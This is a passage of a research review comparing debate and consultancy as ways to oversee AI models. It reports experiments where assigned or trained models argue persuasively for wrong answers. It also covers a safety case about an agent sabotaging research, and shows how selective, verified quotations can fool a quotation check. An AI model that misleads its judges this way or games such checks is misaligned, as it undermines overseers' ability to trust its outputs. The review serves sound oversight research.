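The finding also influenced work on how a developer might argue that a particular system is safe. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2025) outlined such an argument for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The company would train the agent through debate and keep training it while it was in use.

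In the sketch, Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary process that explores every possible argument and counter-argument and has a human judge decide every branch. They assume that this process, though far too large to run, would mostly produce true answers. Debate is supposed to reach the same answers by following a single branch. They identify obfuscated arguments as the main way this could fail, because a single debate might miss an error that exploring every branch would expose.

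One of their key assumptions was that there would be no obfuscated arguments, and they relied on prover-estimator debate, then unpublished, to prevent them. Their diagram has a blank box for evidence that small changes in probability won't alter the answers. They also needed assurance that the agent wouldn't hold back during training and that human judges wouldn't make systematic mistakes. They judged the argument "not strong with current techniques".

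A prover can also define a term differently in different sub-claims, and people who judge only the final small claim may never see the inconsistency. Cross-examination dealt with this problem in 2019, but Buhl and colleagues noticed that prover-estimator debate doesn't include it. They hoped that later protocols would combine the two.

### Testing the repair

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play the prover and the estimator on reading questions from QuALITY. They report that the models exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play instead of learning to reason truthfully. They conclude that training won't necessarily find the strategy that is best in theory.

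That is a gap in the theory, but this experiment is weak evidence that the protocol can't work. Both players were versions of a model with one billion parameters, which is very small by 2026 standards. In trials before training, the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability. The researchers also calculated rewards from other language models' verdicts instead of the consistency checks that the theorem relies on. The reading questions weren't chosen to produce obfuscated arguments, so the experiment couldn't show much about whether the protocol stops them.

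The same weakness affects most of the debate experiments since 2020. Buhl and colleagues point out that these experiments mostly use QuALITY and simple protocols with little splitting, and they list as an open question whether obfuscated arguments actually emerge. In the comments on the 2025 post, Irving wrote that experiments since the original work had been too weak to detect the problem. Barnes wanted experiments to use well-trained human judges and to require very high reliability instead of a statistically significant improvement over a baseline. Her team had adopted this standard in 2019. It matters because a protocol that raises accuracy from 74% to 84% beats its baseline even if obfuscated arguments cause every remaining error.

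No published experiment seems to have tried prover-estimator debate with people. Human provers and estimators might not play well enough to test the theorem, since giving consistent probabilities for many related claims is hard. But people could test the assumption the theorem leaves open. Brown-Cohen and Irving show that stable arguments exist when enough independent evidence supports a claim, and they ask whether a judge can tell if three pieces of evidence are really independent. An experiment could answer that using ordinary questions with known answers, without waiting for a more capable model.

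## Persuasive consultants who argue for the wrong answer

A dishonest debater needs an obfuscated argument only because an opponent can attack anything simpler, so a consultant, who has no opponent, may succeed with an ordinary one-sided argument. Several experiments have measured how often people believe a consultant who defends a false answer, and whether this happens more often as the consultant becomes more persuasive.

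### A worst case of training on approval

Michael and colleagues designed consultancy to exaggerate a weakness of RLHF, which can reward a model for merely sounding truthful. An early example is sycophancy, in which a model agrees with the user's opinions even when they are wrong.

In consultancy, experimenters assign the expert the wrong answer half of the time, so they collect many convincing arguments for falsehoods and have a record of which ones they are. RLHF doesn't instruct a model to defend falsehoods. Convincing ones appear only occasionally, and raters who believe them can't report them. Consultancy is a worst case because the expert actively argues for the falsehood and because most real systems would be wrong less than half of the time.

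The even split also gives the judge the same starting odds as in a debate between one right and one wrong answer. Michael and colleagues let the consultant write twice as much per round as a single debater, up to 1,500 characters with 500 of quotations, so that the judge could read the same amount under either protocol.

Accuracy in consultancy combines two quite different things. Let h be the share of honest consultants the judge believes, and d the share of dishonest ones. If there are equally many of each,

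accuracy = (h + (1 − d)) / 2

A judge who believes every honest consultant and half of the dishonest ones scores 75%, the same as a judge who believes half of the honest consultants and none of the dishonest ones. Measuring how easily a consultant can mislead people therefore requires looking at d separately.

### People and GPT-4 as consultants

The 19 participants in the 2023 experiment took turns as experts and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal argument. They completed 154 debates and 96 consultancies among themselves. They also judged 87 debates between copies of GPT-4 and 76 consultancies with GPT-4 as the consultant.

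With human experts, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies (p = 0.04). With GPT-4 as the expert, they were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, a difference that could be due to chance. On these averages, consultancy looks slightly safer with GPT-4 than with people, and giving GPT-4 an opponent doesn't seem to help.

The results differ when consultancies are split by whether the consultant was assigned the right or the wrong answer. The figures marked "about" are derived from the others, assuming honest and dishonest sessions were equally common.

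| | Human consultants | GPT-4 consultants |
|---|---|---|
| Judge right when the consultant was honest | about 88% | 74% |
| Judge right when the consultant was dishonest | 60% | 87% |
| Judge right overall | 74% | 80% |
| Judge sided with the consultant | about 64% | about 44% |

Dishonest human consultants misled the judge 40% of the time, but dishonest GPT-4 consultants did so only 13% of the time because GPT-4 argued poorly for wrong answers. Judges could often catch it in a clumsy falsehood or get it to supply good arguments for the other side, and either strongly suggested that it had been assigned the wrong answer. An honest GPT-4 consultant gave no such hint, so judges remained somewhat unsure.

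GPT-4 wasn't very persuasive when it argued for the right answer either. It offered 169 characters of new quotations per round, compared with 402 from human consultants, and repeated 26% of what it quoted, compared with 2% for the humans. Judges therefore rejected about a quarter of its honest cases.

Michael and colleagues suggested that debate improves as experts become more skilled, while consultancy gets worse. When skilled people replaced GPT-4 as the experts, judge accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debate and fell from 80% to 74% in consultancy. Neither change is statistically significant, so they only weakly support the trend. The gap in deception is more convincing, because with roughly 40 to 50 dishonest sessions of each kind, chance would rarely produce a difference of 27 points.

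The comparison has other faults. The team began collecting debates in February 2023, introduced consultancy in June and added GPT-4 in July, while the group of participants changed. The significance tests also treat sessions as independent, although the same people and stories appear repeatedly. The researchers ran checks with partial controls, but with a p-value of 0.04, even a small bias could make the result non-significant. The later experiments matter partly because they found the same advantage for debate with different judges and experts.

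The judges' impressions fit the split results. They agreed that human consultancies felt considerably harder than human debates, because they couldn't tell whether the consultant was lying outright or hiding part of the story.

### Picking the most convincing of sixteen arguments

Khan and colleagues replaced the human experts with GPT-4-Turbo and made it more persuasive without any further training. Their main method, best-of-N selection, works as follows when N is 16:

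1. The model writes 16 versions of its next argument.
2. Software checks the quotations in each version against the story.
3. Another copy of GPT-4-Turbo, which can't see the story, reads each version and gives the probability that the answer it defends is right. For a debate, a stock line in which the opponent claims to be right stands in for the other side's reply.
4. The version with the highest probability goes into the transcript, and the other 15 are thrown away.

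Apart from the wording of quotations, the procedure does not check whether an argument is true. It selects for approval by a reader who knows as little as the judge. It resembles RLHF in that respect, although RLHF changes the model and best-of-N only filters the model's outputs.

Human judges who faced these experts chose the wrong answer in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates, a total of 161 wrong answers in 953 judgements. The difference was significant both when judges read finished transcripts (p = 0.001) and when they could ask questions (p = 0.048).

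Those error rates put rough limits on how often dishonest consultants succeeded. If honest and dishonest sessions were equally common, dishonest consultants misled judges at most 44% of the time, since that rate would account for every mistake. In at least 74% of the consultancies where the judge was wrong, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, which puts the lower limit at about 33%. The language model therefore misled people about as often as the debate students had in 2023.

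These results reverse the pattern found with GPT-4 in 2023, in trials held only a few months earlier. Judges did better then against dishonest consultants than honest ones, but here dishonest GPT-4-Turbo consultants were the main reason for the poor results. The two teams used different judges, prompts and questions, so the newer model and the selection of its arguments may not explain the whole change.

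Selection can help a dishonest consultant more than an honest one because the honest one has less room to improve. Suppose a single argument convinces the judge 80% of the time if it is for the right answer and 10% of the time if it is for the wrong one. If the consultant is equally likely to argue either side, the judge's accuracy is 85%. Now suppose the consultant writes 16 independent arguments and picks a convincing one if there is one. An honest consultant gains at most 20 points and succeeds almost every time. A dishonest consultant fails only if all 16 arguments fail, about 19% of the time, so its success rate rises from 10% to 81%. The judge's accuracy falls to about 59%.

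These numbers are made up, but the pattern in the real data is similar. Khan and colleagues pointed out that models trained with RLHF already argue well for right answers and badly for wrong ones, which leaves more room for improvement when arguing for wrong answers. In the debates, the 16 candidate arguments for the wrong answer also varied more in persuasiveness than those for the right answer, so discarding the worst ones made more difference.

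In debate, the other side also picks the best of 16 arguments. An argument that convinces someone who has heard nothing else may stop being convincing once an opponent who has read the story replies. As debaters became more persuasive, those defending the right answer gained more than those defending the wrong one, and judges became more accurate.

### How much of the decline came from the judge

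The evidence that more persuasive consultants make judges less accurate has a weakness in the choice of judge. Khan and colleagues measured the trend with GPT-4-Turbo, which was only 54% accurate with best-of-16 consultants. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* points out that this judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. Because half of the consultants argue for the wrong answer, a judge that agrees that often can't score above 60%. The low score therefore reflects the judge's deference as well as the consultants' skill.

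A smaller experiment with human judges supports part of the trend. Khan and colleagues collected 519 human judgements of two less persuasive models, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5. The gap in judges' accuracy between honest and dishonest consultants was smaller than with GPT-4-Turbo, and judges were less accurate after debates between the weaker models than after debates between stronger ones. The experiment used new questions, so part of the difference may come from their difficulty.

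That experiment is also a reason for caution about persuasiveness ratings from model judges. The two weaker models were 139 Elo points apart in those ratings, but people were about equally accurate with either. A method that makes a consultant more convincing to GPT-4-Turbo may do less to convince a person.

Questioning can reduce a deferential judge's mistakes. When Khan and colleagues extended consultancies to as many as six rounds, with GPT-4-Turbo asking questions between rounds, dishonest consultants became less persuasive and the model judges became more accurate. The researchers suspected that repeated questioning made the judge less inclined to agree. The result is encouraging for careful cross-questioning, though they didn't repeat the experiment with human judges.

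### Training without an opponent

Best-of-N selection leaves the model unchanged. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* tested whether the same difference between debate and consultancy appears when researchers train the expert to win, which is closer to what a developer would do.

To make the judge less deferential, the researchers first fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on the human verdicts from the 2023 and 2024 experiments. The model had agreed with consultants 72% of the time even before the consultants were trained. Fine-tuning made it more accurate and better calibrated. The experts were eight-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, and like the earlier experts they could read the QuALITY story while the judge couldn't.

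In self-play, a model debates a copy of itself. At each of its turns, one side wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued separately from each. The reward for a speech, r, was the judge's average final confidence in that side's answer over the debates that followed from it. Training then pushed the model towards preferring speech 0 to speech 1 with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−γ(r₀ − r₁)))

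where γ controls how strongly a difference in reward counts. The team used a γ of 7 for debate. If one speech leads to an average confidence of 70% and the other to 50%, the model should prefer the first about 80% of the time. The standard version of this training method records only which speech was better, whereas this one also uses how much better it was.

Consultants went through similar training without an opponent. Both kinds of training made the models more persuasive. The trained debater beat its starting version 82.5% of the time. The judge accepted the untrained consultant's answer 36% of the time and the trained one's about half the time.

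On 433 test questions, judge accuracy was four points higher with the trained debater than with its starting version (p < 10⁻⁶), although nobody had told the model which answers were right. The trained consultant didn't make the judge any more accurate.

Training also changed the two models' arguments in different ways. The debater quoted 96% more words from the story than it had at the start. The consultant quoted 70% fewer, though that change was barely significant. In the consultant's second speech, 98% of the quoted material repeated its first. What the debater learned also worked on an untrained GPT-4o judge. Its win rates with that judge and with the judge used in training had a correlation of 0.98 across different stages of training. For the consultant the correlation was 0.51, which suggests that it had partly learned the weaknesses of the judge used in training.

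These results agree with Khan and colleagues' on debate but only partly on consultancy, because accuracy here didn't improve but didn't fall either. One likely reason is that the judge was better calibrated. Another is that the consultant started out weak and, even after training, persuaded the judge only about half of the time. A more capable consultant might have persuaded it more often. The safest reading is that a more persuasive consultant didn't help the judge in either study, and did harm when the judge was too ready to agree.

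The researchers also found a simple partial remedy that doesn't require a debate. Averaging the judge's confidence over two separate consultancies, one for each answer, raised accuracy from 68% to 72%. Part of the improvement could arise because a judge who trusts every consultant too much overrates both answers, and averaging cancels out the excess trust. Double consultancy did better still by showing the judge both cases together.

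### Judges who already had an opinion

The judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* had lived through the COVID-19 pandemic, so they already had views on the topic, unlike people asked about a story they have never read. The researchers screened 650 people and chose 34 with mainstream beliefs about the disease and 34 sceptics. The judges decided whether claims were true, for example that homemade cloth masks block bacteria and viruses less well than surgical masks. GPT-4o played the experts and could cite reference sources. The researchers didn't select its arguments for persuasiveness.

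As described earlier, overall accuracy barely changed with consultancy, which might suggest that the consultant had little influence. Combining the published results by assignment shows that it had a great deal:

| Consultant's answer | Judge's prior beliefs | Judges right before | Judges right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Mainstream | 63% | 86% |
| Right | Sceptical | 61% | 82% |
| Wrong | Mainstream | 64% | 29% |
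| Wrong | Sceptical | 58% | 47% |

Honest consultants raised judges' accuracy by about 22 points, and dishonest ones lowered it by about 24. After talking to a dishonest consultant, judges gave the wrong answer 63% of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 40% for human consultants in 2023, because about two fifths of these judges were wrong before the conversation began. The effect is clearer in the 140 sessions where a judge started with the right answer and the consultant contradicted it. Judges changed their minds in 71 of those sessions, or about half.

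Knowing something about the topic therefore gave judges little protection. Judges with mainstream beliefs abandoned correct answers more often than sceptics did when a consultant contradicted them. They may have been more willing to trust an adviser that cited sources, but the experiment didn't test that explanation. Two language models' classifications of the persuasive tactics showed that consultants relied mostly on evidence that conflicted with a claim, and rarely on stories, rapport or emotional appeals, so a dishonest consultant's case would have looked much like the arguments people are taught to take seriously.

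Judges in both groups were more accurate after debate than after consultancy, but the evidence is weaker for sceptics. Among judges with mainstream beliefs, final accuracy was 71.1% after debate and 55.9% after consultancy (p < 0.01). Among sceptics, it was 69.0% and 64.3%, and the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.2). One chart caption in the paper contradicts the main text by giving p < 0.01 for sceptics too.

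The results also don't show that debate helps people with mainstream beliefs more than it helps sceptics. The effect of debate was significant in one group and not in the other, but that doesn't mean the groups differ. When the researchers tested the difference directly with a statistical model of accuracy, it was not significant (p = 0.13). With only 34 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit for sceptics or exaggerated the gap between the groups.

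### Models that out-persuade debate champions

In 2023, skilled people were reasonable stand-ins for future AI consultants because they were better than GPT-4 at defending a falsehood. They no longer are for written conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with several groups of human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

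In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a model, and rated it again. One group of persuaders was made up of 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time, and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than an unrelated conversation did, and the models moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

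Coaching the debaters narrowed the models' lead to 4.1 points. Forty-three of the original debaters came back for two four-hour sessions in which they practised against the model, saw how well their earlier conversations had worked, and read what the model would have written in their place.

The advantage disappeared when the researchers limited a model to about 50 words per message and made it wait about 90 seconds before replying, roughly matching the debaters. Without those limits, models wrote an average of 294 words per message and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 under the limits. The number of claims predicted each group's persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing errors. Whether they felt that their partner had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's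 claims that were inaccurate.

These experiments don't measure deception in the sense used in consultancy. A policy position has no answer key, so someone who comes to agree with it hasn't necessarily made a mistake. The participants weren't trying to work out which of two answers was correct, and they had no verified quotations to rely on. A lead of 4.6 points on an opinion scale can't be converted into a rate at which judges would choose wrong answers. The fourth experiment, in which a model raised more money for Save the Children than professional fundraisers did, is even less like judging a fact.

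But the results do undermine the reassuring part of the 2023 data. If an opponent seemed unnecessary because GPT-4 argued badly for wrong answers, that reason no longer holds for a model that argues better than champion debaters. Khan and colleagues' trials and the COVID-19 claims had already shown more directly that later models could mislead judges. If the models' advantage extends to defending false answers, human consultants are no longer the hardest test available.

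Hackenburg and colleagues' findings on message length also suggest testing much shorter messages in consultancy and measuring h and d separately. Khan and colleagues allowed consultants up to 300 words per round, about as much as the unrestricted models wrote per message in 2026, so their limit probably did little to reduce the advantage of length. A stricter limit might make falsehoods less convincing, but it would also leave an honest consultant less room for evidence, so overall accuracy could rise or fall.

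In a follow-up five to ten months later, the models' effect on participants' opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is somewhat reassuring for politics but less so for oversight, because a judge's verdict may feed into a model's training, or lead someone to act, within minutes of the conversation.

### Does an assigned liar prove anything?

Someone might object that consultancy is circular because researchers assign a model the wrong answer and the model then defends it. On this view, the result shows only that models can lie when told to, not whether they would mislead anyone of their own accord.

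Consultancy experiments mainly test the judge rather than the model. How often a supervisor accepts a falsehood depends on how often the system argues for one and how often the supervisor then believes it. In consultancy, the consultant is made to argue for the wrong answer half the time, and the experiment measures how often the judge believes it. Suppose that a system gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and that judges believe its right and wrong answers as often as they believed those of the human consultants in 2023. They would accept about 792 right answers and 40 wrong ones, so nearly 5% of the accepted answers would be false. This estimate requires knowing how often judges believe wrong answers, and waiting for a model to produce enough convincing falsehoods unprompted would be a slow and risky way to find out.

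The judge also faces the same problem whether or not the falsehood is deliberate. A model that sincerely repeats a mistake it learned in training can write the same paragraph as a model assigned to argue for it. If the paragraph convinces people, training on their approval will reinforce it in both cases.

The prompts in Khan and colleagues' experiment weaken the objection further. Each expert's prompt contained the rules, its assigned answer and the conversation so far. The researchers advised against telling a model that its answer was wrong or that it should deceive, because models trained with RLHF then tended to give up. The assignment therefore explains why a consultant defended a false answer, but the defence became more convincing because the researchers selected for whatever persuaded a reader with no access to the story. In the self-play study, the trained consultant likewise began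 to repeat itself because training rewarded only the judge's confidence. Both findings concern optimizing for approval, which developers do whenever they use RLHF.

The objection is stronger against treating the measured rates as forecasts. Assigning consultants their answers distorts the rates in several ways, not all in the same direction. The experiments on stories used the most tempting wrong answer to each question, whereas a model's natural mistakes may be easier to spot. But the judges knew that half of all consultants were wrong, so they were probably more suspicious than someone using a chatbot that is usually right.

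Honesty training can make dishonest consultants artificially weak. On exam questions and similar tasks, Khan and colleagues found that models assigned a wrong answer often conceded or admitted to errors in their own argument, and changing the prompts didn't solve the problem. This was one reason they used long stories, where a model can usually find quotations that seem to support either side. Michael and colleagues warned that if researchers train debate systems using only models that already tend to be honest, the honest side never learns to answer the best lies. They warned that those lies may then first appear in a much more capable system.

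These distortions affect the comparison between debate and consultancy less than they affect the rates themselves, because both protocols use the same questions and the same kind of expert. Even that comparison can't show how often a model would defend a falsehood without being assigned one. That requires experiments on models that learn to mislead people without being told to.

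## Invented and selective quotation

A consultant who has read a story can mislead a judge who hasn't read it by inventing a quotation. Without the text, the judge can't tell the invented line from a real one. In a debate, the opponent can object that the line isn't in the story, but the judge then has only one expert's word against the other's.

Researchers dealt with invented quotations by having software compare each quotation with the source. Several teams have used some version of this check, and it mostly works as intended. But it confirms only that the quoted words appear in the source, so an expert can still choose which parts of the source the judge sees.

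### How the check works

In the version that Khan and colleagues used for language models, checking a quotation takes four steps:

1. The expert puts special markers around any words it copies from the story.
2. Software removes punctuation and capital letters from both the quotation and the story, then searches the story for an exact match.
3. If the software finds a match, it labels the quotation as verified. Otherwise it labels the quotation as unverified.
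4. The judge reads the argument with the labels in place, under instructions to trust only verified quotations.

Human judges saw verified quotations in green and unverified ones in yellow. The experts also saw the labels in later rounds, and they were instructed to point out when an opponent had offered no direct quotations.

Ignoring punctuation keeps a misplaced comma from discrediting an honest expert, but it can occasionally hide a change of meaning. For example, the software treats "No, sales are banned" and "No sales are banned" as identical. A bigger problem is that the software checks only the text between the markers, so an expert can write anything around a verified quotation, including a false account of who said it and why.

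### Two versions from 2023

Michael and colleagues called their checked passages "certified quotes". Their interface also listed these beside the debate in the order they appear in the story, which helped judges fit the events together. When GPT-4 argued, the researchers warned it in the prompt that it would be disqualified immediately for any quotation it hadn't copied word for word.

In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan (2023) used the verified and unverified labels that Khan and colleagues later adopted. He wanted to know whether models at the level of Claude 2 were good enough for debate research. A debater model read a text from QuALITY and wrote one argument for each of two answers, and a judge model saw the arguments but not the text. Earlier models at Anthropic had struggled to engage with an opponent over several rounds, so the debater wrote each argument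 without responding to the other.

The software labelled a quotation as unverified even if the debater had made only a harmless copying error. Radhakrishnan set no limit on how much of the text a debater could quote. He would have added one if debaters had started quoting whole passages to win, but the amount of quotation stayed roughly constant during training.

He trained the models on 1,586 questions and tested them on another 500. The debater received a reward for the argument the judge preferred and an equal penalty for the losing one, and both grew with the strength of the judge's preference. The judge learned to predict the right answers. For comparison, a "blind" judge learned from the same questions without seeing any arguments.

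| Training step | Judge who read the arguments | Blind judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

The judge's lead grew from about 6 points to about 11. That is encouraging but modest, since the blind judge got two thirds of the questions right with no help. The results also can't show how much the quotation check contributed, because the judge always had it alongside the arguments.

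The check did not cover style. In early runs, when only the debater was being trained, the debater learned to open by granting that the right answer might seem correct at first glance, then claiming that a closer look supported the wrong one. The judge favoured this opening until it was trained alongside the debater.

One of the published transcripts shows how the check can hurt the honest side. The question is where a character named Dan took Blote, who wanted to acquire a time machine. The right answer is a prison. The argument for the wrong answer, a time-machine factory, contained only verified quotations, including Blote's remark that "this must be the assembly area". The argument for the prison included a passage in which Dan says "This is where they do time", but the software labelled that passage as unverified. The debater may have invented some of it or miscopied a word. Either way,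 a judge who followed the instructions would have discounted the most direct evidence for the right answer.

### Whether the judge believes the label

Labels are useful only if judges pay attention to them, and at first the model judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment didn't. The team tested this on 150 questions by removing the quotation markers from finished debates, or relabelling one side's verified quotations as unverified, without changing the wording. The judge's accuracy stayed about the same, so it was believing unverified quotations as readily as verified ones.

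The team then explained the labels more explicitly and told the judge to consider them while reasoning. The judge started to use them, so its accuracy was high when the wrong side's quotations were labeled unverified and low when the right side's were. The researchers still listed belief in unverified quotations among their judges' remaining biases and classed it as a form of sycophancy.

Relabelling is a good test because it changes only the label, so nothing else can explain a different verdict. It also confirms the danger in Radhakrishnan's transcript, which is that a judge who follows the labels will penalize an honest expert for a copying error as heavily as a dishonest expert for inventing a quotation.

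Better debaters invented fewer quotations. GPT-4-Turbo's quotations were mostly verified, while Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo invented more. The team counted a quotation as fake if it was more than seven words long and had no measurable overlap with the story. Debaters also used more verified quotations when the researchers selected their most persuasive arguments or had them revise after criticism. This is probably because the model scoring the arguments was shown the verification labels, so an invented quotation made an argument less likely to be chosen. If so, competition leads debaters to choose real evidence well instead of inventing it, which a dishonest debater can also do.

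Khan and colleagues also tested how quotations affect the judge's accuracy, using GPT-4-Turbo as both expert and judge. They let the experts use only quotations, only arguments, or both. In both debate and consultancy, the judge was least accurate with arguments alone and most accurate with quotations alone. The researchers argued that dishonest experts can lie more easily without quotations, and that allowing only quotations mainly helps the expert defending the right answer. They kept arguments in their main experiments because people find that format more natural to read.

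The experts' explanations made the judge worse, which is an awkward result for debate. Parrish and colleagues found similar but less clear results in experiments with people.

The comparison doesn't show how much the verification itself helps, because removing the quotations removes both the evidence and the check on it. A direct test would keep the quotations and remove only the labels. The advantage of bare quotations may also be limited to stories. Most people can understand a line of dialogue without help, but a layperson given unexplained sentences from a physics paper might learn nothing from them.

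### Every quotation genuine, the conclusion false

A short invented story shows what the check can't stop:

> Captain Orlo told the crew he would never sell the ship. "She has carried my family for sixty years," he said. That night the engineer found him in the cargo bay with a buyer from Vesta. "I signed this morning," Orlo told her. "Say nothing to the others until we dock."

The question is whether Orlo kept the ship or sold it. He sold it, but the consultant is assigned to argue that he kept it. The consultant opens with two quotations about Orlo's loyalty to the ship. The judge, who is fairly careful, asks whether anyone ever tried to buy it. The consultant replies that someone did and that Orlo sent him away, and supports this with a third quotation.

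| Verified quotation | What the consultant claims | What the judge can't see |
|---|---|---|
| "he would never sell the ship" | Orlo had ruled out a sale | This is only what he told the crew |
| "She has carried my family for sixty years" | He was too attached to part with it | He said it to the people he was deceiving |
| "a buyer from Vesta" | Orlo turned the buyer away | Orlo had already signed |

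All three quotations pass the check. The consultant presented Orlo's lie as fact by starting the quotation five words into the sentence. The claim that he sent the buyer away is false, but it contains no quotation, so the software never checks it. Even the judge's sensible question backfired, because the answer included a genuine quotation and probably made the consultant seem more open.

A better tool might show the judge the whole sentence around each quotation. The judge would then see that the first quotation had been cut, but still wouldn't see the scene in the cargo bay. An opponent who had read the story could quote "I signed this morning" and explain who said it.

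### Evidence the judge never saw

Michael and colleagues found that this kind of omission was the most common cause of mistakes in consultancies between people. The judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant in 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong (about 13 of 25).

One published example uses a story called *The Cool War*, in which a Russian spy named Pashkov sells small arms to Cuban agents. The judge had to decide why he did this. The correct answer was that he wanted to use the Cubans as scapegoats, and the wrong answer was that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans. The wrong answer has good support in the story, because Pashkov tells the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." In a consultancy where the expert defended the wrong answer and used this remark, the judge didn't reach the right answer.

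Another judge, who heard a debate on the same question, gave the wrong answer a 70% probability after the opening speeches. The honest debater then quoted a later passage in which Pashkov leaves an ammunition invoice, stolen from the Cubans, in a car where it will incriminate them. The judge had also kept demanding the full text around the arms sale. The dishonest debater eventually supplied part of it, which included Pashkov slipping that invoice into his pocket. The judge finished 99% sure of the right answer, partly because the dishonest debater had never contested the later evidence.

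Judges can try to do the opponent's job themselves. In feedback sessions, Michael and colleagues' participants collected some methods:

- Ask the consultant to extend a particular quotation, giving the line numbers.
- Ask for passages from parts of the story that the consultant hasn't mentioned, even at random.
- Describe how events would have gone if the other answer were right, and ask the consultant to disprove it.

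These sometimes worked. But participants learned that a dishonest consultant who is asked for evidence on the other side can reply that the story contains none. An honest consultant would often give the same reply truthfully. Khan and colleagues also noticed that when questioning produces no contrary evidence, the judge can't tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it.

Michael and colleagues expected this problem to get worse with more skilled experts and larger bodies of evidence. The corresponding figure in Khan and colleagues' experiment was 74%, which fits that prediction, but different people assigned the causes, so the increase may not be real. Missing evidence was clearly a much more common cause of error in that experiment than failed quotations. An honest expert's use of unverified quotations contributed to only 3% of the wrongly judged consultancies and none of the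 wrongly judged debates. A tool that checks wording can do little about missing evidence.

### Model judges and invented references

Most of the model judges that developers use to grade answers or rank chatbots work without a quotation check. False authority can mislead these judges, as researchers had already found without sandwiching experiments. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) traces the research from Zheng and colleagues, who described judges' preferences for certain positions and longer answers, to Ye and colleagues, who included authority among twelve types of bias. Chen and colleagues compared human and model judges and found that authority cues could mislead both.

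*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) paired true and false claims with real and fabricated citations in more than 220,000 prompts. Across seven models, adding either kind of citation raised the rate of hallucination, meaning false or made-up output. The effect was largest when a fabricated citation accompanied a true claim, with an increase of 3 to 22 percentage points. Simple deference can't easily explain that, because a model that deferred to the citation would have accepted a true claim. The prestige of the journal made almost no difference. The results suggest that an invented reference can do damage even when the claim attached to it is correct, though the experiment didn't test the judging of debates.

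*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) tests judges more directly. A language model rewrites a wrong answer to include one or two fake citations and some academic jargon, leaving the claim unchanged. It also rewrites the right answer to sound casual and hesitant. This is a severe test, but a judge who picks the wrong answer might be reacting to either the fake citations or the right answer's hesitant tone.

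Even a one-word label can change a verdict. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), model judges favoured answers labelled as written by an expert over those labelled as written by a person, and ranked those labelled as written by a model last. Swapping the human and model labels on pairs of answers from one dataset changed GPT-4o's choices by 16 points and Gemini's by 22. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports the same ranking and finds that judges almost never mention the labels in their written explanations. The two studies are too similar to count as independent confirmation. If the finding holds, reading a judge's explanation won't reveal this bias, so researchers would have to change the label and run the judgment again, as Khan and colleagues did with quotations.

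Khan and colleagues largely fixed their judge with better instructions, but that may not work elsewhere. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) describes several cases where it failed. Judges shown an answer's supposed earlier scores moved their own scores towards them, even when told to ignore them. Models that audit code missed more faults after receiving false assurances from another tool, and instructions didn't reliably help. Judges often ignored a wrong reference answer, so they don't accept everything they are given, but a team can't assume that a warning in the prompt will be enough.

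The study's own experiment is even closer to selective quotation. It tested whether model judges noticed that a document was out of date when an incomplete record suggested otherwise. In one version, the record falsely listed the document as "in force", and in another it contained only the true statement that no replacement was recorded. The judges caught fewer outdated documents in both versions, although they had the relevant documents. The true statement misled them because the record was incomplete, just as a genuine quotation can mislead a judge who sees only part of a story.

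### What could replace the source text

The quotation check is useful infrastructure where an exact source exists. It takes few resources, it needs no expert once someone has supplied the text, and teams can add it to debate, consultancy or other protocols. Someone overseeing a model that summarizes contracts or medical records could use it almost unchanged. The basic idea also appears outside sandwiching. Khan and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Menick and others about teaching models to support their answers with verified quotations.

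Khan and colleagues cautioned that their results apply only where debaters can give the judge verified evidence. Without it, they wrote, a debater defending the wrong answer could make up a story in which that answer was right, and the judge would have no way to find out. In other fields, they expected useful versions of debate to rely on other checkable evidence, such as simulators for mathematics and experimental data for physics. Michael and colleagues similarly suggested running code for disputes about programs, linking to web pages for open-ended questions, and proposing real experiments for unsettled science.

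Code is probably the easiest case. If two experts disagree about whether a program sorts lists correctly, the judge can run it, and neither expert can fake the output. A dishonest expert can still pick ten lists that the program sorts correctly and leave out the empty list that makes it crash. But a single failure settles the question, and the judge can use software to generate thousands of test lists without relying on either expert. A judge who hasn't read a story has no equally easy way to search it for a counterexample.

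Science is harder because a published paper can be wrong, whereas a story is the final authority on what happens in it. Software could catch invented references by confirming that a paper exists and contains a particular sentence, but it couldn't confirm that the study was sound or that ten others hadn't contradicted it. In the COVID-19 experiment, dishonest consultants who could cite reference sources still talked many judges out of right answers. Khan and colleagues left open whether their approach would work with a much larger set of evidence, such as the scientific literature.

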